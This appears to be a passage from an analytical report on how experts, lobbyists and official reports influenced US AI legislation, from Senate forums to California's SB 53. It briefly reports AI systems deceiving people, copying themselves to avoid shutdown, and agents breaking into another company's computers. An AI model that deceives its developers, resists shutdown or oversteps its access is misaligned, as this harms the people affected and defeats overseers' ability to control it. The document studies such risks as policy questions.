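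The bill also had a powerful supporter in Jeff Clayton, head of a trade association for bail insurers, who helped draft it and testified for it. These insurers lose business when courts release people without bail, which the software made easier. The interest account of policymaking explains this law at least as well as any information-based account.

Illinois shows that support for AI rules can depend on the remedy. In 2019 both parties supported a law requiring employers to tell job applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews, and to get their consent. Two years later, an amendment required some employers to report the race of applicants and hires. The amendment carried no penalties, but a group of Republicans voted against it.

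In Colorado, a 2021 bill on the use of AI in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote after insurers testified on one side and civil rights and consumer groups on the other. No academics took part. The next year, six academics supported a bill to restrict facial recognition in schools and policing, and some Republicans voted for it. The academics may have helped, but the second bill also faced much weaker opposition. Only two witnesses spoke against it, and the police chiefs' association wanted a pause in buying the technology.

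Jacobson and colleagues describe one tactic in these cases as "subsystem shopping", or attaching a new issue to whichever policy area has the easiest politics. Idaho's sponsor, for example, presented his bill as about technology and government, not crime. The researchers warn that the resulting agreement can be shallow, because a Republican may accept a disclosure rule to prevent stricter regulation while a Democrat accepts it as a first step towards stricter regulation. They studied only bills that passed, so they could not tell how often party conflict stopped a bill from passing.

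Someone who briefs legislators on frontier AI faces the same choices. A proposal that companies publish their safety tests is more like the first Illinois law, and a mandatory off switch is more like formal regulation. If the survey is right, Republicans might accept the same description of the risk for both proposals but support only the first. In that case, changing the off-switch bill would win more of their support than presenting more evidence of the danger.

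### Party and AI after ChatGPT

Public events soon changed opinions more than any of these emails likely did. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 500 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and about 500 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. Support for regulating AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. Hatz and colleagues cannot rule out other causes, but no trial of a briefing on any subject in this field has changed legislators' public positions by 25 points.

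Local officials from different parties disagreed less about what AI would do than about what government should do, much as in the survey of state legislators. Of the local officials, 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. The deficit model's first premise was therefore true of many of them by their own account, though most already supported regulation.

General support for regulation does not determine which bills pass. In *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) examined 385 AI bills and found that states with Democratic voters or governors introduced more of them, particularly if those states were also wealthy or had young populations. They distinguish states that lack the resources to act from states whose politics discourage it. A briefing might save a poorly staffed legislature some work, but it is less likely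 to change a conservative majority's view of regulation.

*The Bottleneck in AI Governance* (Khan, Akengin and colleagues) analysed 1,419 state AI bills from 2017 to 2026. Whether a bill reached a floor vote depended mainly on its referral to a specialist committee, and whether it then became law depended mainly on support from both parties. These results favour spending more time with committee members and possible allies in the other party, instead of giving every legislator equal attention, as a mass email does.

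AI was still not a simple party issue by mid-2026. Levy (2026), in *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI*, reports that Illinois legislators almost unanimously supported a bill on catastrophic risks from advanced AI. In Utah, a similar bill stalled after the White House told legislators in a one-sentence memo that it was "categorically opposed". The timing does not prove that the memo stopped the bill, but the memo gave Republican legislators a clear party cue and no information about the risk.

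## The US Senate's AI forums, congressional staff and lobbyists, 2023 to 2024

In the year after ChatGPT's release, members of Congress heard much more about frontier AI than state legislators had in 2021, and from far better-known people. They heard some of it in public and under oath, and a good deal more in closed forums, staff offices and meetings with lobbyists. Congress had passed no law to regulate frontier AI by the end of 2024, so any effects of these briefings were on what members believed, said and proposed.

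### The hearing of July 2023

On 25 July 2023, three witnesses testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee: Yoshua Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. Five of the subcommittee's eleven members attended, according to the Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024).

Amodei concentrated on biological weapons. Anthropic had spent six months studying the danger with biosecurity experts and found that AI tools could already supply some of the knowledge that attackers cannot get from textbooks, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei saw a substantial risk that the tools would supply all of it within two to three years. His forecast held up fairly well, given that in 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models could provide such help.

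Bengio said that human-level AI could arrive within a few years or a few decades, and asked Congress to license developers. Russell wanted a kill switch for any system that broke into other computers or copied itself. *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* also proposed taking systems off the market if they violated basic safety requirements.

Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, had read the written testimony beforehand. He opened by saying that it reinforced the public's nightmares about AI out of control, and that he had concluded the country needed a regulatory agency. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records him later saying he thought all three witnesses agreed that superhuman AI was perhaps a couple of years away. Bengio answered that it could also take a couple of decades. Amodei's estimate of two to three years had referred to biological weapons, and he expected truly autonomous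 models somewhat later. Blumenthal had understood the warning but left out the uncertainty, which is a common risk of conceptual use.

The Republican Josh Hawley took the testimony in another direction, saying the "true nightmare" was a world in which two or three corporations controlled AI and became governments unto themselves. He first asked Amodei how much of Anthropic Google owned. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was most interested in fake election advertisements, and Blumenthal's first question was about the 2024 election. Each senator connected the unfamiliar risk to a subject they already cared about, much as the coalition account predicts.

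By October, Blumenthal and Hawley had agreed on a joint legislative framework that included licences for companies working on advanced AI. Bengio and Russell had both supported licensing, so their advice may have shaped the framework. But Blumenthal had listed licensing among his preferred rules before either of them spoke.

He claimed a more direct effect for two earlier hearings, where witnesses had said that Section 230, the law that shields social media companies from many lawsuits, should not cover AI. He said that he and Hawley had introduced a bill to exclude AI from Section 230 "based on that feedback". This would be instrumental use if the testimony gave them the idea. But Hawley already wanted Americans to be able to take technology companies to court, so the testimony may have helped justify the bill rather than prompted it.

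### Nine forums behind closed doors

Chuck Schumer thought ordinary committee hearings were not enough for a technology developing so quickly. With the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and the Democrat Martin Heinrich, he held nine private AI Insight Forums between September and December 2023. *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023) reconstructs who attended and what they said, mostly from information provided by participants.

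About 60% of the 22 guests at the first forum were well-known figures from technology companies, including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's Sam Altman. Later guest lists were more mixed. Five of the 15 guests at the forum on work came from trade unions, for example, though only three of the 21 at the national security forum came from unions or civil society groups.

Senators' interest fell off quickly. More than 65 attended the first forum, but Miller lists only two besides the four hosts at the eighth, which was on "doomsday scenarios". Guests and congressional staff made the room more crowded than usual that day. Most senators who learned anything from the eighth forum must therefore have learned it from an aide.

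### What the eighth forum heard

On 6 December Schumer asked 17 guests to state, in 30 seconds or less, their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)", the probabilities they assigned to catastrophe and to a good outcome from AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make such AI safe, gave a double-digit figure for doom. Hodan Omaar, of a technology policy think tank, compared the risk to that of physicists creating a black hole with a particle accelerator. Russell refused to give a number, because people can still decide what happens.

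The written statements show the disagreement better. Bengio (2023) argued in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* that nobody knew how to make advanced AI reliably follow its developers' intentions, and that a system with the wrong goals might deceive people or copy itself to avoid shutdown. He wanted governments to treat a potentially catastrophic system as unsafe until its developer proved otherwise, as they do with new drugs. He also wanted a regulator to hold a one-way off switch. He conceded that people can be only so confident about dangers that researchers have not yet reproduced in a laboratory.

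In *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) went much further, writing that human extinction was the most likely result of building smarter-than-human AI before solving this problem. He asked for licensing, a registry of advanced chips, and an international coalition whose members would not build such AI until scientists agreed it was safe. Chips matter to this plan because they are hard to obtain and necessary for training the most capable systems.

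Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, considered people like Bourgon themselves a danger. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, Casado (2023) said that predictions of the end of humanity came with little or no data and distracted from problems such as cyberattacks. He argued that licensing would help large companies shut out start-ups, and that heavy regulation would give China the lead in AI. He also defended open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, saying that thousands of outsiders can find and fix its flaws.

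The argument about open source depends on whether outsiders can understand what they are inspecting. Programmers can read ordinary code, but an AI model consists largely of numbers, trillions of them in Bourgon's description, and reading them does not tell anyone what the model will do. Casado had already claimed that the industry had "solved" this problem. It had not, and a senator without a technical aide had little chance of knowing that. On the other side, Bengio noted that it had cost only a few hundred dollars to strip the safety protections from Meta's Llama 2, a model that anyone could download.

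Other guests rejected the choice between these positions. According to Data & Society (2023), its director, Janet Haven, told senators that the best way to address future risks was to address the harm AI was already doing to Americans. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor, called fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped" in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023).

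Russell told Miller that the guests who put the chance of doom at zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. He took this as a sign that people's financial interests determine their beliefs. He may be right, but people who think AI is safe are also more likely to invest in it, which would produce the same pattern. And Amodei, who had as large a stake as almost anyone, had warned the Senate about catastrophe in July. No transcript exists, so nobody outside the room can check Russell's count.

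### From the forum to the roadmap

In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, Schumer (2023) listed what he thought everyone could agree on: AI could bring great benefits and serious risks, open-source competition could help with safety under some conditions, the country needed guardrails, and the federal government should help research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He left out licensing, the off switch and the chip registry. According to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*, he also told reporters that the panel had been calmer than the experts who warn that AI threatens civilisation. Bourgon's statement was not obviously calm, so Schumer seems to have been describing the panel's overall tone.

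In May 2024 the four senators who hosted the forums published their conclusions in the Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate*. According to the roadmap, the work had begun with three briefings for senators in summer 2023, including the first classified briefing for all senators devoted to AI. The roadmap's most concrete recommendation was to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI research and development outside defence. On frontier risk, the senators asked committees to work out when developers should have to test a model before releasing it, and to assess how likely human-level AI was and how dangerous it would be. They did not propose licences, a new regulator or an off switch.

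The Senate roadmap covered the subject Bengio and Bourgon had raised but did not adopt their remedies. It kept research funding and further study, which Casado could also accept. This is roughly what one would expect from four senators of two parties who needed to sign the same text.

The emphasis on funding also came before most of the testimony. After the second forum, in October, one participant told Miller that Schumer thought of the series as AI's version of the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidised computer chips and research. The four hosts had already introduced a bill when Schumer announced that forum, with eight of the nine forums still to come. The bill called for reports on AI and a programme to reward people who find flaws in AI systems. The later forums may have made the hosts take loss of control more seriously, but they did not change the kind of policy the hosts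 preferred.

### Should the doors have been open?

People speak more freely when nobody is recording them. A closed session can also let legislators ask basic questions without embarrassment, which British parliamentarians valued, according to García Martínez. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming expected the first forum to be a "nothingburger" but said she had learned a lot. However, senators could not ask questions at that forum, so it lost one of the main advantages of privacy. Freer discussion also did not always help the less powerful guests. At the fourth forum, the chief executive of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, reportedly took up much of the two hours shared by 16 people.

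Hickok and Rotenberg had objected to the secrecy from the start. In June 2023 they and the youth group Encode Justice wrote to Schumer asking for public hearings and the release of the briefing materials. In November 2026 Hickok and Rotenberg argued that secrecy had contributed to the failure of bipartisan AI bills, because without hearings neither the press nor the public understood why Congress needed to act. Schumer blamed the failure on Senate Republicans, who he said had left the negotiations.

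Their complaint about the record is fair, though the Senate did publish most of the written statements. The US Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists 15 of the 17 guests. Bourgon (2023) notes in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* that participants had up to five pages each to make their case. The public never got a record of the questioning, including whether anyone challenged Casado on the claim that AI models were now explainable and, if so, how he answered.

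The claim that secrecy helped stop legislation from passing is weaker. Blumenthal and Hawley held their hearings in public, with sworn witnesses and a full transcript, but their licensing plan did not become law either. Hickok herself had publicly warned a House committee in March 2023 that the country lacked guardrails. Openness would have made the Senate's reasoning easier to judge, but it was not enough to get a bill passed.

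### Fifty to seventy meetings with staff

After the last forum, Rounds said it was time for the committees to step in. Committees and members' offices both rely heavily on staff. An advocate who uses the name Orpheus met many staffers in May and June 2023, while working at the Center for AI Safety. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* (Orpheus and hath), he estimates that he had 50 to 70 meetings, most of them arranged by emailing people he did not know.

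A typical congressional office has a chief of staff at the top, then a legislative director, legislative assistants and legislative correspondents, with interns and fellows at the bottom. Orpheus mostly met assistants and correspondents. Rank is only a rough guide to influence, because a member may trust an intern who knows the subject.

Staff told him they were desperate to learn about AI but had not had time. Many asked very basic questions, such as what a large language model is. He had expected them to laugh at the idea of extinction, but several said they already worried about it. But most had no intention of doing anything. They were glad someone else was thinking about the problem, and they had perhaps a hundred other priorities.

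For these offices, the deficit model's premises that staff know little about the risk and will accept it once briefed look about right, but its premise that they will then act looks wrong. The evidence is limited because staff who answer a stranger's email about AI are more curious than those who delete it, and Orpheus notes that staff are supposed to be kind to visitors. He also seldom made loss of control his main point, which he later regretted, so staff may have been agreeing with a milder claim.

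About a tenth of the offices were thinking of introducing AI legislation or helping to lead someone else's. Many staff asked whether he had draft legislation, and he did not. He had worked on a response of more than 20 pages to a federal consultation, and halfway through the trip he started bringing a one-page summary. By his count, he found about four people who cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help a bill, about one for every 15 meetings. He thinks finding them was most of what the trip achieved.

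One reader, who had tried to work on AI policy in Washington in 2018, was astonished that the account never mentioned committees or their chairs. In his view, a small minority of members hold most of the power, and the least powerful offices are the easiest to visit. Their staff see as many people as possible and make them all feel heard, so an advocate could have 70 pleasant meetings without reaching the people who negotiate a bill.

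Orpheus agreed that committees were extremely important. A bill normally has to get through one before the full chamber debates it, and the chair decides which bills the committee discusses and for how long. Many bills die there because no member treats them as a priority. AI bills are harder to plan for because Congress has no AI committee and several existing ones can claim them. The objection is a good one if the aim was to pass a bill, but it matters less for Orpheus's main aims, which were to raise awareness and find out what offices thought. Still, the four useful contacts would have helped more if they had been in the offices of the right chairs.

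### Fellows whom a philanthropy paid for

In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, about the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon is a non-profit that places fellows with technical training in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, and pays their salaries. A fellow works in an office for a year or two, far longer than the half hour a visitor gets. Open Philanthropy provided Horizon's first funding, nearly $3 million. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna finance Open Philanthropy, which has long been concerned about catastrophic risks from AI.

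Three of the four forum hosts, Heinrich, Rounds and Young, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Blumenthal had a Horizon fellow who came straight from OpenAI. US law allows such arrangements, and other organisations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also fund congressional fellows.

Tim Stretton, who works on congressional oversight at a watchdog group, saw a conflict of interest because fellows might help write rules for Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested, and OpenAI, which had received $30 million from Open Philanthropy. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought the network would draw attention away from present harms such as bias. She also thought licensing would protect the leading companies from competitors, a concern shared by Casado, an investor who agreed with her about little else.

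Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that the programme pursued no particular policy and did not select fellows for their views on AI risk. In a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy had invited candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but said that they did not have to share any worldview. Zwetsloot added that Congress should have its own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists did not overpower it, and that he hoped programmes like his would become unnecessary. Open Philanthropy's spokesman argued that rules for frontier models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic but not smaller companies.

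Neither the companies' positions nor the results fit a simple account of capture. Altman had urged Congress to license advanced AI, while a co-founder of Anthropic opposed licensing because it looked "like picking winners". The roadmap did not include licences, though it probably would have if the fellows had controlled their hosts' AI policy. The fellows may have helped to keep catastrophic risk on the agenda, which is easier to do and harder to detect. Heinrich's office said that senior aides supervised its fellow, and Young's said that its fellow did little work on AI.

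It is still reasonable to demand disclosure of funding, because a senator who hears the same warning from a fellow in her office, a think tank and a witness may believe that she has three independent opinions when one funder supports all three. Jeff Alstott worked at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that spring. He said he had shared a licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff, and he later testified to a Senate panel. Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, said that this and other testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", which suggests that he was already frightened.

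### Industry lobbying as education

Companies had many more people in Washington. Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* found that 2,136 individuals lobbied the federal government on AI in 2023, about four for every member of Congress. The total rose from 1,552 in 2022 to 3,410 in 2023 if each lobbyist is counted once per client. Most of this lobbying had little to do with frontier risk. Technology companies accounted for only a fifth of the lobbyists, according to Public Citizen. A hospital chain or a bank may have wanted only a say in the rules for its own business.

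The lobbyists' method resembled a briefing. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* describes them explaining the technology with slides and short papers. Craig Albright, whose trade group represents Microsoft and OpenAI among others, called education "the primary thing that we do". Varun Krovi, who lobbied for the Center for AI Safety's political arm, also praised this approach, saying he thought it builds trust because the lobbyist is not asking for a vote.

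Campaigners and companies both acted as if members of Congress lacked information, and the companies could afford to supply much more of it. Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared an academic's position to trying to explain something in the front row of a heavy metal concert. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, said the lobbyists constantly argued that the United States should not copy the European Union's AI law.

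Congress passes few bills on any subject, so the lack of legislation is weak evidence that the campaign worked, although lobbyists and lawmakers cited it as proof. Access is easier to show than influence. In March 2024, between the last forum and the roadmap, Young discussed open innovation and American leadership in AI with Casado at Andreessen Horowitz's summit (Casado 2024, *Why America Must Lead in AI Investment with Senator Todd Young*). Young may have attended because he already agreed, so his appearance doesn't show that he was influenced.

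### Two representatives and their doubts

Politico reported in 2024 that a loose campaign led by IBM and Meta, with Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and others, had made important lawmakers less worried about advanced AI. One example was Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who in 2023 had said that frontier AI "freaked" him out and had called for regulation. A year later, as co-chair of a House task force on AI, he said that being scared was not enough for legislation and that he would need to know what harm he was trying to stop.

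Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chaired the task force, had spent months talking to IBM and its allies. He said that licensing frontier AI was "the wrong path" and that his colleagues had become more realistic about the dangers of AI, which he said did not include "an army of evil robots". His remark is secondhand evidence of his colleagues' views, and it does not show that he had ever been more worried himself.

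Commercial interests clearly affected what these lawmakers heard. Meta gave away its models and Nvidia sold the chips, so neither would have welcomed licences. But a company with an interest can still be right, and the case for extinction risk in 2023 did rest mostly on argument. Legislators have difficulty judging how much to learn from visitors who would say the same thing whether or not it was true.

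Suppose a representative thinks it equally likely that frontier AI is dangerous or safe, and five lobbyists tell her that it is safe. If she treats them as independent experts, each of whom would deny a real danger half the time, her odds of danger halve with every visit:

$$1 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = \tfrac{1}{32}.$$

She then puts the chance of danger at about 3%. Suppose instead that the five share an interest, so they count as one source, which would deny a real danger 90% of the time. Hearing the same words then lowers her odds of danger only to 0.9, a chance of about 47%. The same calculation applies in reverse to five advocates with one philanthropic funder.

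Lieu's question was a good one, regardless of who prompted it. Amodei had already given the Senate a fairly specific answer about biological weapons, but many warnings about loss of control were still too vague to show what a law should forbid. Orpheus came to a similar view and later advised advocates to bring draft legislation and clear explanations of particular dangers.

By the summer of 2026, Lieu was sponsoring the AI Kill Switch Act. His change of position is better explained by his having earlier lacked a specific danger to legislate against than by lobbying alone, since doubts caused only by lobbying should have lasted as long as the lobbying did. Public alarm had also grown by then, so he may have been following his voters too. For Obernolte and the colleagues he described, the reporting fits either explanation.

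## The International AI Safety Report and California's frontier AI report

A senator who hears from rival experts, as many did in 2023, has to decide how far to trust each of them. Governments can reduce this problem by asking a group of experts to write one report on where they agree and differ. Civil servants probably encounter outside expertise on AI most often through such reports. Two came out in the first half of 2025: the *International AI Safety Report*, which some 30 governments supported, and a report on frontier AI that Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, requested for his state. Less than four months after the California report appeared, Newsom signed a law that mentions it by name.

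### Who writes the international report

At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, governments agreed to support an international report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, described the first full edition as the work of 96 experts and thanked the UK government for starting the process and agreeing that the scientists should have complete independence.

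According to Bengio and colleagues, a team of more than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. A fuller draft then went to senior researchers, civil society groups, companies (including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI) and a panel of people nominated by governments and international bodies. Panel members could give only technical feedback, and the writers decided which comments to accept.

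Many of the panel's members in 2025 were officials or government advisers, such as Canada's chief science adviser, France's national coordinator for AI and the chief scientific adviser of the UK technology department. An official who has to comment on a draft of more than 200 pages probably reads it more closely than a minister who receives the finished report, so the review may be the most effective briefing in the process. The review doesn't reach every government. A US Commerce Department official sat on the 2025 panel, but the 2026 edition doesn't list the United States among the countries with nominees.

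### Disagreement and the lack of recommendations

Bengio wrote in 2025 that contributors to the International AI Safety Report still disagreed on questions "minor and major" about what AI can do, how dangerous it is and how to reduce the danger. They thought progress over the following months and years could be anything from slow to extremely rapid. Where experts differ, the report describes the range of views and the missing evidence. The 2026 edition also uses forecasts and scenarios from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. These may be more useful to an official than knowing only that experts disagree.

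Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University, who helped write both editions, thinks the report is the best available summary of evidence for AI policy but does not create scientific consensus. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) compares it with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The climate panel's authors meet repeatedly to debate their differences. If they cannot agree, they express uncertainty in standard terms tied to probability ranges and may record dissent. Bommasani proposes that NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, organise a similar process for AI.

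A campaigner briefing a minister can fairly say that the International AI Safety Report takes loss of control seriously, but it would be misleading to add that 96 experts agree on how likely it is.

Neither edition recommends any policy. Their stated aim is to give policymakers scientific information and leave decisions to them. There is probably a practical reason too, since a panel with nominees from China, the European Union, Saudi Arabia and (in 2025) the United States would have struggled to endorse the same law. The lack of recommendations makes the report easier for many governments to accept, but less useful to an official who already accepts the risk and has to draft policy. The congressional staff Orpheus met in 2023 asked for draft legislation, which neither edition provides.

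### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" facing policymakers rather than recommending what they should do. They can act early on weak evidence, or wait and risk acting too late. Until the dilemma is quantified, it gives them no reason to prefer either choice.

Let $p$ be the chance that a danger is real, and $q$ the chance that a real danger does its harm before good evidence arrives. An early measure costs $c$ and has a chance $e$ of preventing a loss of $L$. To keep things simple, suppose that once good evidence arrives, a government can always adopt a measure that works, and one that acted early can correct its measure for free. Acting early is then better on average when

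$$c\,[1 - p(1-q)] < p\,q\,e\,L.$$

The left side is the extra amount a government expects to spend by acting early, because a government that waits pays only if the danger proves real and the evidence comes in time. The right side is the expected loss that acting early prevents. If $p$ is 10%, $q$ is 30% and $e$ is 50%, acting early makes sense when the loss would be at least 62 times the cost of the measure. Two officials who accept the dilemma can therefore still disagree about licensing if one thinks the loss would be 20 times the cost and the other thinks it would be 10,000 times.

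*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended easing the dilemma with policies that produce evidence, such as requiring companies to publish their safety practices and report accidents. These rules are fairly inexpensive and should bring evidence sooner. If they cut $q$ from 30% to 10% in the example, the loss would have to be about 182 times the cost before a stricter early measure made sense. Reporting can thus make it more reasonable to postpone stricter rules, which may be one reason some companies that opposed those rules could accept a reporting rule.

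### What officials have done with the international report

Peter Kyle's speech in Munich is a possible example of conceptual use, but his connection with the report seems to make it weaker evidence. A month earlier, he and the French AI minister, Clara Chappaz, had signed a foreword to the 2025 edition that called it "a tool to inform policy". His department had also published the report, so he had good reason to promote it whether or not he had learned anything from it.

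The ministers' forewords are a symbolic use of the report. In the 2026 edition, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, praised the report as essential for policymakers and looked forward to a summit in India. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote that for his country AI safety was closely tied to inclusion and fair access to data and computing power. The 2025 edition had a chapter on the global divide in AI research, but Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks at the frontier and left that chapter out. Vaishnaw seems to have used his foreword to bring the subject back into the report.

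The international report's influence is easiest to trace in California. Bommasani and colleagues based their account of AI's abilities and risks directly on the 2025 edition, which they summarised as finding clear evidence for harms such as scams, and growing but unsettled evidence for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. California's law names the last three dangers in its opening findings. This is close to instrumental use, but only the law's wording shows it, because the findings explain why the legislature acted and impose no duties on companies.

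Legislative staff in California also quoted the evidence dilemma to answer critics who thought there was too little evidence to justify regulation. They were supporting a bill whose author had been trying to regulate frontier AI since the year before, so this was symbolic use. It was also quite skilful, since an opponent of the bill could have quoted the same passage for its warning about acting too early.

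The two reports are not fully independent. Bommasani was a lead writer of the California report and a writer of the international one. Percy Liang and Dawn Song were senior advisers to both projects in 2025, and Bengio reviewed the California draft. A legislator who treats the California report as separate confirmation of the international one would count some of the same judgements twice.

None of these examples shows how many officials read the international report. The people who write forewords to it or quote it in public are not typical readers, and download counts would not show who read it or how closely. Governments could find out more by sending a short summary to randomly chosen officials, then later testing what they knew and asking how they had used it.

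### Experts inside government

The UK's AI Security Institute supplied nine of the 14 people in the secretariat of the 2026 International AI Safety Report. The institute also tests models before companies release them, so the UK government has staff who know the evidence at first hand and remain available after the report's publication. A civil servant drafting a reporting rule can ask a colleague at the institute whether a definition makes sense, then check again after revising it. In the trials in American cities, officials were much more likely to adopt a change that fitted an existing routine, and in-house advisers are well placed to suggest such changes.

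In-house advisers are hard to study because their advice to ministers usually stays confidential. An outsider can count the institute's staff but cannot tell which of its suggestions a minister accepted. Because the government funds them, in-house advisers may also hesitate to press a warning that ministers do not want to hear.

Politicians can also point to in-house expertise as a reason not to legislate. When Newsom vetoed California's first frontier AI bill in 2024, he cited expert work already under way at the US AI Safety Institute and his own state agencies. But some commenters on the California report questioned whether the state had enough technical expertise to regulate AI at all.

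Governments can give expert advisers a more formal role. Under the European Union's AI Act, a scientific panel can issue an alert about a model that may pose a systemic risk, even if the model falls below the law's numerical thresholds. In California's weaker version, the Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year from 2027 on whether to change the definitions in the state's law, but the legislature can ignore the advice.

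### From a vetoed bill to an expert group

California's first attempt was SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety protocols before training, keep the ability to shut the model down, hire outside auditors and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a model caused death or serious damage, the penalty for a first violation could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or about $10 million for a model at the threshold.

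The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), reproduces much of his veto message. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system would be used in high-risk settings. He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science".

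California Governor Gavin Newsom requested information on frontier AI from Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who runs the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their group published a draft report in March 2025, received more than 60 comments and released the final version on 17 June.

Bommasani and colleagues argued that policymakers should not wait for proven harm. They also counted historical comparisons, simulations and tests as evidence, and pointed out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because that prediction rests on well-tested physics, whereas they describe the science of testing AI as immature. Their history of the tobacco industry is more persuasive. Tobacco companies suppressed research on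 the harm their products did, and governments could not act on findings they had never seen. Bommasani and colleagues suggested that a government should not have to rely on a company's word, but did not suggest that AI companies had the same motives as tobacco companies.

The experts said their report did not argue for or against any particular bill. Most of their eight principles concerned openness: companies should disclose more, outsiders should be able to check those disclosures, and the state should find out when something goes wrong.

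### Matching the report to the law

According to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and the state Senate passed it on 28 May, three weeks before the final report. At that stage the bill was mainly meant to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster, and no senator voted against it. It became a transparency bill only in July, with the report as its stated basis.

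Committee staff then compared the bill with the report, passage by passage, and suggested changes. For example, they quoted the experts' case for independent assessment and noted that the bill did not yet require any. Wiener agreed to add annual audits from 2030. Documents rarely show so clearly how an expert's sentence led to a clause in a bill, and this is the best-documented instrumental use of expert advice on frontier AI described so far.

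The record from September shows weaker evidence of the experts' influence. That month, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote a second analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), which lists what Wiener had since removed or weakened to satisfy opponents. He had dropped the audits, protection for contractors who blow the whistle, and the attorney general's power to update the law's definitions, and had cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

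| What the experts recommended | What SB 53 requires | What existed already |
|---|---|---|
| Companies should publish their safety practices | Large developers publish a safety framework, and a summary of their risk assessments with each new model | Several leading companies did this voluntarily |
| Whistleblowers should have protection, perhaps including contractors | Employees who work on safety risks have protection, but contractors do not | SB 1047 and the early version of SB 53 protected whistleblowers |
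| Developers should have to report serious incidents, and users should be able to | Developers report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in danger, and members of the public may report | New York's legislature had passed a bill with a 72-hour deadline |
| Outsiders should assess risks, and independent researchers should have legal protection | Large developers disclose how they use outside assessors | SB 1047 required audits |
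| Rules should not depend on company size, or on computing power alone, and should be easy to update | The strictest duties apply above $10^{26}$ operations and $500 million in annual revenue, and a state department suggests updates | SB 1047 used computing power and training cost |
| Companies should reveal more about training data and how people use their models | Nothing | A 2024 state law covered training data |

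The definition of an incident can greatly affect what developers must report. The experts wanted a narrow list of reportable events at first, so that trivial reports would not overwhelm officials, but they also valued reports of near misses. In the final law, loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's computers. If nobody was hurt in such a break-in and the damage came to less than $1 billion, the developer would have to report it only if the agents had deceived the developer itself in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe. As a result, the rule may miss some of the most informative early warnings it was meant to provide.

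### How the wording changed

AGORA's database of AI legislation includes the text of the law as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Several of the law's opening findings repeat the experts' principles almost word for word, but the differences show what legislators were unwilling to put into law.

The experts named three ways to increase transparency: whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations, and public information. The law's version of this sentence leaves out third-party evaluations. In July the bill's findings still referred to "growing evidence" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, which was also the experts' view. Legislators changed this to "concern" in the final law. They also deleted a phrase about "current information deficits" and a finding that companies can know much more than the public about the effects of their technology.

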